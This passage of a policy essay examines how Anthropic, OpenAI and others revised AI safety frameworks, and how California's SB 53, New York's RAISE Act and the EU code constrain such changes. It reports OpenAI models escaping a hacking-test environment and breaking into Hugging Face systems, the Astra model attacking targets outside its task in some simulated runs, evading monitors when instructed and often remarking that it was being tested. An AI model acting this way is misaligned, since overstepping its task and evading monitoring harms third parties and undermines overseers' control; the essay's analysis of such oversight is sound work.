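The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is not very suspicious, because it had not yet found that any model had reached a level that would have required a pause. The timing is more suspicious for the lower research threshold, which Anthropic removed two weeks after saying it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached it. The May 2025 change to the security standard has the most suspicious timing, because Anthropic was about to put that standard into effect.

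Anthropic was less clear about what it had weakened. Its announcement of version 3.0 admitted that parts of the old approach had failed and promised "more realistic unilateral commitments", but it never used the word "pause", so readers had to infer that the pledge was gone. Karnofsky said plainly that the move away from the pledge was the biggest change in the new version, but he said it in a personal post that many readers of the official announcement wouldn't have seen.

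Outsiders can check some of the reasons. The US government hasn't passed the kind of regulation Anthropic hoped for, and what RAND wrote about security is public. Outsiders can't check how much pressure staff felt, whether the company could have reached SL4 in two years, or what would have happened after a pause. Anthropic could have published an estimate of how long SL4 would take, with sensitive details removed.

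The changes are also hard to trace. Anthropic keeps every old version on its website, and it published redlines for version 2.2 and for the first three updates to version 3.0, but its list of versions shows none for version 3.0. A table of old and new commitments would have been readable, even if a redline of a complete rewrite might not have been. In the new policy, the company promised to record differences between versions in a changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 just calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement, which doesn't mention the research threshold or the removal of nuclear and radiological risks.

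Anthropic did make substantial new commitments in return. The risk reports cover models that the public can't use, the roadmap sets goals that people can check, and the trust can demand a review that managers might not want. Most of these commitments give people better information without limiting what the company can do, but one could stop a model. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals make the extra risk small, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

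## Did OpenAI's framework hold when a model reached its highest risk level?

In August 2026, less than six months after Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused some of its work, added protections and released the model on 3 September. In February it had applied the same framework to an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and critics accused it of leaving out a safeguard the framework required.

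### What do High and Critical mean?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each, OpenAI looks for risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model counts as High if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and as Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no real precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

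Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model from theft during development. If the model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before using it on a large scale inside the company.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI hadn't yet decided what those safeguards should be, so it promised to "halt further development" of any Critical model until it had. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

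The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### How did the 2025 version change the rules?

OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023).

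| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk no higher than "medium" once safeguards are in place | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Condition for developing a Critical model | Risk no higher than "high" once safeguards are in place | Halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then meet it |
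| Outside checks | Independent audits of the risk evaluations | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks they are warranted and feasible |
| Competitor clause | None | Yes, with conditions |

Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI would run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and release it only if the model with safeguards scored "medium" or lower. OpenAI later called this approach flawed, and the criticism was fair. A model that refuses every obvious request would do well on these tests, but an attacker with a week to try might still get around its refusals.

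OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for deciding when a risk has been sufficiently minimised. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the new structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI hadn't said how confident it had to be in its safeguards, and that the framework therefore wasn't much of a commitment.

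One change made the rules stricter. In the 2023 version, a model's ability to find and exploit flaws counted as Critical only if it worked "across all software projects", which is close to impossible. The 2025 version requires only that it work on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra might not have met the older condition. OpenAI's change log lists 12 changes but omits this one and the loss of the independent audits.

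OpenAI was much more open about dropping persuasion. In 2023 it had planned to rate a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2025 it said it would deal with persuasion through its other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. It argued that the problem needed society-wide solutions and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The second reason is fairly weak, because the definition had hardly changed since 2023, when OpenAI tracked persuasion anyway. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that society could not cope with persuasion at the old Critical level even if it tried to prepare.

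The competitor clause applies when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Suppose Tarn requires its filters to withstand 100 hours of expert attack, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model with filters that experts get round in ten. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Tarn could lower its standard to, say, 20 hours. It would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and share evidence that its filters were still better than the rival's.

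OpenAI's competitor clause is stricter than the one Anthropic used from late 2024, which applied as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold. However, OpenAI tells its advisory group to consider the risk that other companies' models already create whenever the group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards look acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

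### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguard

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

The dispute was about the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

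The framework's text mostly supports the critics. OpenAI lists misalignment safeguards among the requirements for a High cybersecurity model, with no condition about autonomy. The company can point to the adjacent description of the risk, in which a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy might get round OpenAI's monitoring. But in an appendix, OpenAI treats a lack of autonomy, which tests should show, as one way to *meet* the requirement. If OpenAI had no reliable test, it couldn't meet the requirement that way.

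*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also describes cybersecurity as the only category in the framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment. This is good evidence of what the wording conveyed, because the description is a general reading of the new framework, not part of an argument about one model.

Still, the requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so selling the model to customers didn't breach it. Critics would need to show that OpenAI's own staff were using the model widely. That seems likely for a company's best coding model, but Gallagher doesn't establish it. OpenAI may also have meant something narrower than it wrote. If so, it could have corrected the wording before the model was ready, when nobody could suspect it of adjusting the rule to fit the product.

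Of the outcomes described for Tarn, this is closest to corner-cutting, because OpenAI left the framework's text unchanged but did less than readers had understood the framework to require. The case also shows why an untestable condition is convenient for a company. If a safeguard applies only to autonomous models and nobody can measure autonomy, the company never has to conclude that the safeguard applies.

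### Astra and the training pause

The events that led to the Astra pause began with other models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment during a hacking test and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

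| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| After the incident | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week pause, says its largest planned training run is still on hold and promises to revise the framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
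| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before. It stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. It had not finished testing the model, so it was acting on a possibility.

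The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept training Astra on a smaller scale under stricter controls. It said the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them back wouldn't have delayed the version it released in September.

#### What did it cost?

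OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. The Next Web overstated this by describing it as a fifth of the machine. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 chips are running work that needs monitoring, the monitoring takes another 60 chips, or 6% of the total.

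OpenAI gave no figure for lost revenue or the cost of the idle training time. Mia Glaese, who leads safety at the company, said in August that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

OpenAI's precautions limited what customers could do with Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this would block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws. OpenAI also warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt harmless tasks.

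### What caused the pause?

The Hugging Face incident is the best explanation for the two-week pause in training. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The timing also fits. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a conference earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). OpenAI didn't decide that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August, so part of the slowdown had probably begun before the framework required it.

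The framework probably explains more of what happened next. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all of the model's work with tools and gave Astra its strictest security rules. The incident was a good reason to protect all of OpenAI's advanced models, but it doesn't explain why Astra got extra protections from that date. Staff also already had a written rule and a name for the level, so they didn't have to start by arguing about whether a dangerous model needed safeguards before release.

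In February, with the same framework in place and no publicly known disaster, OpenAI chose the reading that required less of it. In August, just after its models broke into another company, it slowed down. This suggests that the break-in mattered a lot, although Astra was also a more dangerous model, and the framework's requirements are much plainer for Critical models than for High ones.

Outside pressure may have contributed too. An article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's website reported that lawmakers were calling for new measures after the recent security incidents. The White House was also developing a process for reviewing models before release. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that its new measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach. Pachocki instead cited an urgent need to raise standards across the industry. That may be true, but a company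 in this position would probably say it even if it weren't.

It is harder to tell whether Astra was ready to ship before September. OpenAI hadn't announced a date, but it apparently had an internal schedule, because a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of plans to delay the release. Still, the model came out only 27 days after the 7 August statement. That gap is about as long as the second delay to OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025, and the company might have spent some of it on ordinary preparation.

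Competition would have encouraged OpenAI to keep going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. OpenAI therefore slowed some of its training while one of its main rivals did not pause, and it still released what it called its most capable model within weeks. This shows that a leading lab can withstand a short pause by itself, but it is weak evidence about the pauses of a year or more that worried Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky.

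The case doesn't look like escalation of commitment either. OpenAI had presumably spent a great deal on Astra, but it responded to bad news by slowing down and spending more on protection. It did seem set on releasing the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported this intention on 10 August, three weeks before the company judged the safeguards sufficient. Such an early intention would be worrying if later tests had gone badly and OpenAI had ignored them, but the published results were mixed.

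### What did outside testers find?

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra produce working attacks on a protected browser and operating system, and OpenAI rated the model Critical.

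With evidence like this, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold, as the bank staff who avoided risky ratings would have been tempted to do. Its decision to rate Astra Critical anyway is the strongest sign that the framework was working. But the rating also held OpenAI back less than it might have. By the time OpenAI confirmed it on 1 September, the company had already built the safeguards and restarted its large training run, and it announced in the same post that Astra could go ahead. A Critical rating may even help to sell a model, since it shows customers how capable the model is.

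The evidence on misalignment was less reassuring. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never attacked tempting targets outside its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 55% of runs at its highest setting. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a different simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. There, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

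Nobody was harmed, because the institute simulated everything. Astra often suspected this, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. If it attacked only when it believed the targets were fake, it might behave better with real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. It found low rates of deception but said these were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned, partly because of the short testing period and partly because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. It made such remarks in about half of the samples at the highest setting. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

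The safeguards against misuse did better. Four private testing companies looked for reliable ways round them and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI was relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection in case the model's training failed.

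The 2023 framework might have been harder to satisfy on this point. It required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model wouldn't start dangerous tasks of that severity on its own. OpenAI had some evidence that Astra behaved better than Sol, but given what the institute and Apollo reported, it would have struggled to call that evidence dependable.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated the system card to warn that a lack of failures in its tests didn't prove the model would be reliable elsewhere. It recorded the change in a dated log, where readers could easily find it.

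### Did OpenAI set the standard before Astra met it?

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for the safeguards. OpenAI can argue that it followed this rule. It set out stricter controls on 7 August, stopped work that didn't meet them, and restarted the large run only after putting its new requirements in place. On a stricter reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a complete standard. The framework doesn't define how detailed the standard must be, so it is hard to settle whether OpenAI complied.

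In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI described a very similar hypothetical case, a forecast that a model in training would become Critical in cybersecurity. In that example, an outside audit confirmed that the safeguards were good enough before training continued. OpenAI mentioned no such audit when it announced the 2026 restart.

The 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones, so OpenAI had to work out what would be sufficient while it already had a Critical model that it wanted to sell. This makes the order of events more troubling for the release. On 1 September OpenAI described the two dangers its safeguards had to address, misuse and misalignment, and announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. It based this decision on an internal report and published only a summary.

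Suppose Tarn had never promised that its filters would last 100 hours, spent the summer improving them until they lasted 40, and then declared that 40 was enough. That might be sensible, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had based the number on the danger or on what the filters could do. OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern had the same weakness.

OpenAI had some excuse, because nobody could have known in 2025 exactly what a model like Astra would need, but it had foreseen the problem and expected to revise the framework before it arose. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in a separate document on its legal obligations. It did not promise the revision until 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. By then it had also dissolved its preparedness team, which The Next Web says the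 company described as streamlining.

OpenAI said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and release, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It gave no date and doesn't appear to have published the rewrite by early December 2026, so it is too early to say whether the new framework will retain the promise to halt, settle the argument about misalignment safeguards or define a standard for Critical models. In the Astra system card, OpenAI said the framework required safeguards for internal use because of the model's hacking skills "and ability to act autonomously". That wording is consistent with the reading it defended in February, so the same dispute could recur with the next model that has High hacking skills and uncertain autonomy.

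## Do laws and outside reviewers make revisions more honest?

OpenAI can decide what its rewritten framework will require, but the law now requires it to disclose the changes. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest labs to publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any material change. New York will introduce similar rules in 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that is stricter in some ways. This makes it riskier for labs to revise their frameworks quietly. But labs still write their own frameworks, and in the United States they can openly replace a strong promise with a weak one.

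### What must a lab do after changing its framework?

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must have a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

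That last rule gives a lab's promises legal force. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. It risked only bad publicity then, but could have been fined for the same breach five months later.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 30-day rule. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and could require labs to send it their frameworks. This may be the most useful difference between the two laws, because an official who has every version can compare them without relying on the lab's summary.

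The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must show this by other means. Companies that sign must record how and why they changed their safety framework and, at least once a year, list any occasions when they failed to follow it, with reasons. Neither US law requires such a list.

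| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Duty after a change | Publish the text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it |
| What the public sees | The framework, with some redactions allowed | Same | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
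| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office to write rules | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a lab with $20 billion in revenue. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments cut the state's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes similar cuts in New York from $10 million and $30 million.

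Suppose Tarn cuts its filter test from 100 hours to 20 on 31 May and launches its model the next day. Under SB 53, it has until 30 June to publish the new framework and a justification. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments by launch day, so readers might learn that the filters got only 20 hours of testing. But Tarn doesn't have to mention there that the standard was 100 hours the day before.

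SB 53 also doesn't define a material change or require a lab to list everything it has weakened. A company could justify its biggest change and leave out several others, which Zhu found labs already do. xAI dropped the limit on dishonesty in its June 2026 framework, which doesn't give a reason. If that was a material change, xAI owed the public a justification, though it may have published one elsewhere.

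The EU code puts some limit on how far signatories can weaken their frameworks, because they must keep them "at least state-of-the-art". A lab that dropped a protection its rivals still had might struggle to meet that standard. But if all the labs dropped it together, they could argue that the state of the art had changed.

### Why does Anthropic have two frameworks?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document, which still contained the pledge to pause.

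| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with SB 53 and other rules | Anthropic's view of best practice |
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated AI research |
| Safeguards | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher | At least the existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons |
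| Outside checks | Anthropic must describe how it uses outside assessors | Yearly check on procedures, and reviews of risk reports in some cases |
| Cost of a breach | A fine of up to $1 million | Mainly damage to Anthropic's reputation |

The legal framework covers some risks that the voluntary one doesn't. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks by models acting without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic could remove nuclear and radiological risks from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but removing them from its compliance framework would have been harder. The law therefore seems better at keeping labs from dropping risks from their frameworks than at keeping them from weakening their promises about those risks.

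Anthropic said it had two documents because its voluntary policy should reflect best practice even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. This is reasonable, because if every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy could lead to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have removed its more ambitious goals, and the public would know less about what the company was trying to do.

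Gallagher sees the arrangement as an effort to minimise Anthropic's legal commitments. The company put its detailed promises where the state couldn't enforce them and gave the state a less detailed document. She expects other labs to follow if the most safety-conscious lab does this.

A law like SB 53 can reward a company for promising less, as Tarn's earlier numbers show. When missing the launch date would cost Tarn $8 million in lost business, launching in June is worth $80 million and waiting until September is worth $77 million. If Tarn is certain to be fined $1 million for breaking the 100-hour rule, June's value falls to $79 million and Tarn still launches then. If the fine is $10 million, June's value falls to $70 million and Tarn waits. But if Tarn's legal framework promises only "appropriate" testing, launching in June probably violates nothing and is worth $80 million again. Higher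 fines therefore give labs more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make vague ones unless someone else sets a minimum standard.

Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It announced the change, but SB 53 may not have required an announcement, because the pledge was in the voluntary document. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025, so Anthropic had a practical reason to keep the pledge out of a legally binding text. There is no evidence that this was its motive.

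The law still partly covers the voluntary policy. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them, so Anthropic can weaken the policy but can't lie about following it. A prosecutor might also argue that the policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which the law defines broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. That argument appears untested.

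Some of what the company offered in place of the pledge overlaps with its legal duties. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the same information that California expects in regular summaries about models used internally. But California keeps those summaries confidential, so the public still gains when Anthropic publishes its reports.

### Has anyone enforced these rules?

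As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have announced any fines under SB 53. Outsiders can't easily tell how many complaints the state has received, because the law exempts employees' reports from public records requests. The attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of these reports in 2027.

The best-known complaint that might fall under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released a month after the law took effect. If critics are right that OpenAI left out a safeguard its framework required, the company may have broken the law as well as its promise. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general would therefore have to show what the framework required and that this framework was the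 legally binding one. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

The Hugging Face incident revealed a different gap in California's law. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the state's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't cover the break-in. This may be because most incidents that labs must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and nobody had been hurt. Late in the legislative process, lawmakers had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

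On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, including behaviour that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

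These changes would close the gap that OpenAI's own models had exposed. The company had disclosed the incident even though no law required it to. The changes would also require rivals to do some of the monitoring that OpenAI had just started paying for, so the request made commercial sense too. But the proposals Constantin describes wouldn't stop a lab from weakening its framework.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Using these powers well takes expertise. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

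### What does the White House Accord add?

The US federal government has so far preferred agreements with companies. When it announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord.

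The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for four of its goals. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan. Companies face no penalty for missing any of these deadlines.

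Companies must hire auditors before the standards for internal controls are due. This order may just be practical, since an auditor needs time to learn how a lab works. But it could also mean that auditors help write the standards while working for the companies they will audit.

The accord could still work better than most voluntary promises. The White House named the companies and gave them all the same date, so rivals and reporters will know when to ask. This makes the accord much more like the Argentine bank's scheduled handovers than the emissions targets that nobody checked.

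### What can an auditor establish if the standard is weak?

If Tarn's framework requires outside experts to have 100 hours with its filters and they had only five, an auditor can report a breach. But if the framework requires only "appropriate" testing, the auditor can report only that managers considered five hours appropriate. Gallagher objects to relying on audits alone for this reason. She thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

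A pass like that could do harm if customers took it as evidence that the model was safe. But the auditor has learned that Tarn's experts had five hours, and publishing this would let readers judge for themselves. An auditor with access to internal records could also have found out when Google ran its extra tests on Deep Think, or how widely OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither finding requires a strong standard, so how much the auditor can see and publish matters at least as much as whether the company passes.

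METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report with some authority because it had seen non-public material. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a promise to use such organisations would encourage people to build them. Demand from six large companies looking for auditors in the same month might also encourage this, provided the companies want thorough auditors.

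Companies may prefer lenient auditors, and credit rating agencies were more lenient with their most profitable clients. The EU code partly addresses this problem. Signatories must explain to the AI Office why they chose an outside evaluator or used none. They must also leave evaluators in control of publishing their own findings.

#### Can staff talk to reviewers?

Documents may not show that a manager discouraged a test or that a team stopped raising a problem, so reviewers also depend on employees. SB 53 bans retaliation against safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

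SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. The protection doesn't extend to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who reports a breach of the legal framework is reporting a violation of SB 53, but one who reports a breach of a voluntary policy may have to show a serious danger or rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's final law leaves out whistleblower protections and outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

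OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

Whichever account is right, other employees may now be less sure what they can safely tell an evaluator. A company needs to protect some secrets, including details that could help attackers, but it could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may discuss and with whom. Anthropic took an internal step in this direction in March 2026, when it published a policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might breach its Responsible Scaling Policy.

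### Who should write the standards?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should lead.

The labs' record partly supports him. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety margin that its staff later found they couldn't measure with confidence. If legislators had written that margin into law in 2023, companies might have spent years pretending to measure it. xAI may also have been right to move away from its first test of dishonesty, though it handled the change badly.

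Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think AI companies should write their own. She points to US financial reporting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit, writes the accounting rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, oversees it. Companies prepare their own accounts, but they can't redefine profit after a bad year. A similar body for AI could set a minimum filter test and revise it as attackers improved, without waiting for a new law. Tarn could still ask for a lower standard, but it would have to persuade a body that didn't need the model to launch in June.

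Such a body would need experts who understand the most advanced models, and many of those experts work for the labs. Its job would also be harder than an accountant's, because people have much more experience measuring profit than measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

A survey of executives by Graham and colleagues suggests another limit. The executives were far less willing to change their accounting assumptions to reach an earnings target than to cut spending on things like research and maintenance. Strict accounting rules may have made the accounts more honest while encouraging companies to make harmful cuts that auditors wouldn't challenge. A lab might similarly follow the official test exactly but spend less time on a danger the test didn't cover.

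Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes companies must achieve, and private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. The government would license and supervise these bodies. Competition might produce better methods than a single board would. But if labs could choose which body oversees them, some would look for the most lenient one, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licences.

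Competition makes it hard for one lab to keep a demanding safety rule, and a law that makes the lab disclose the rule doesn't change that. If rivals must meet the same minimum standard, the lab gives up less by following it. Anthropic has moved towards supporting a common minimum. In June 2026, it called for compulsory testing and for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

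The federal government could instead remove existing rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws might conflict with an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI rules. In March, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks to replace them. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal system at least as strong as the measures the company proposed.
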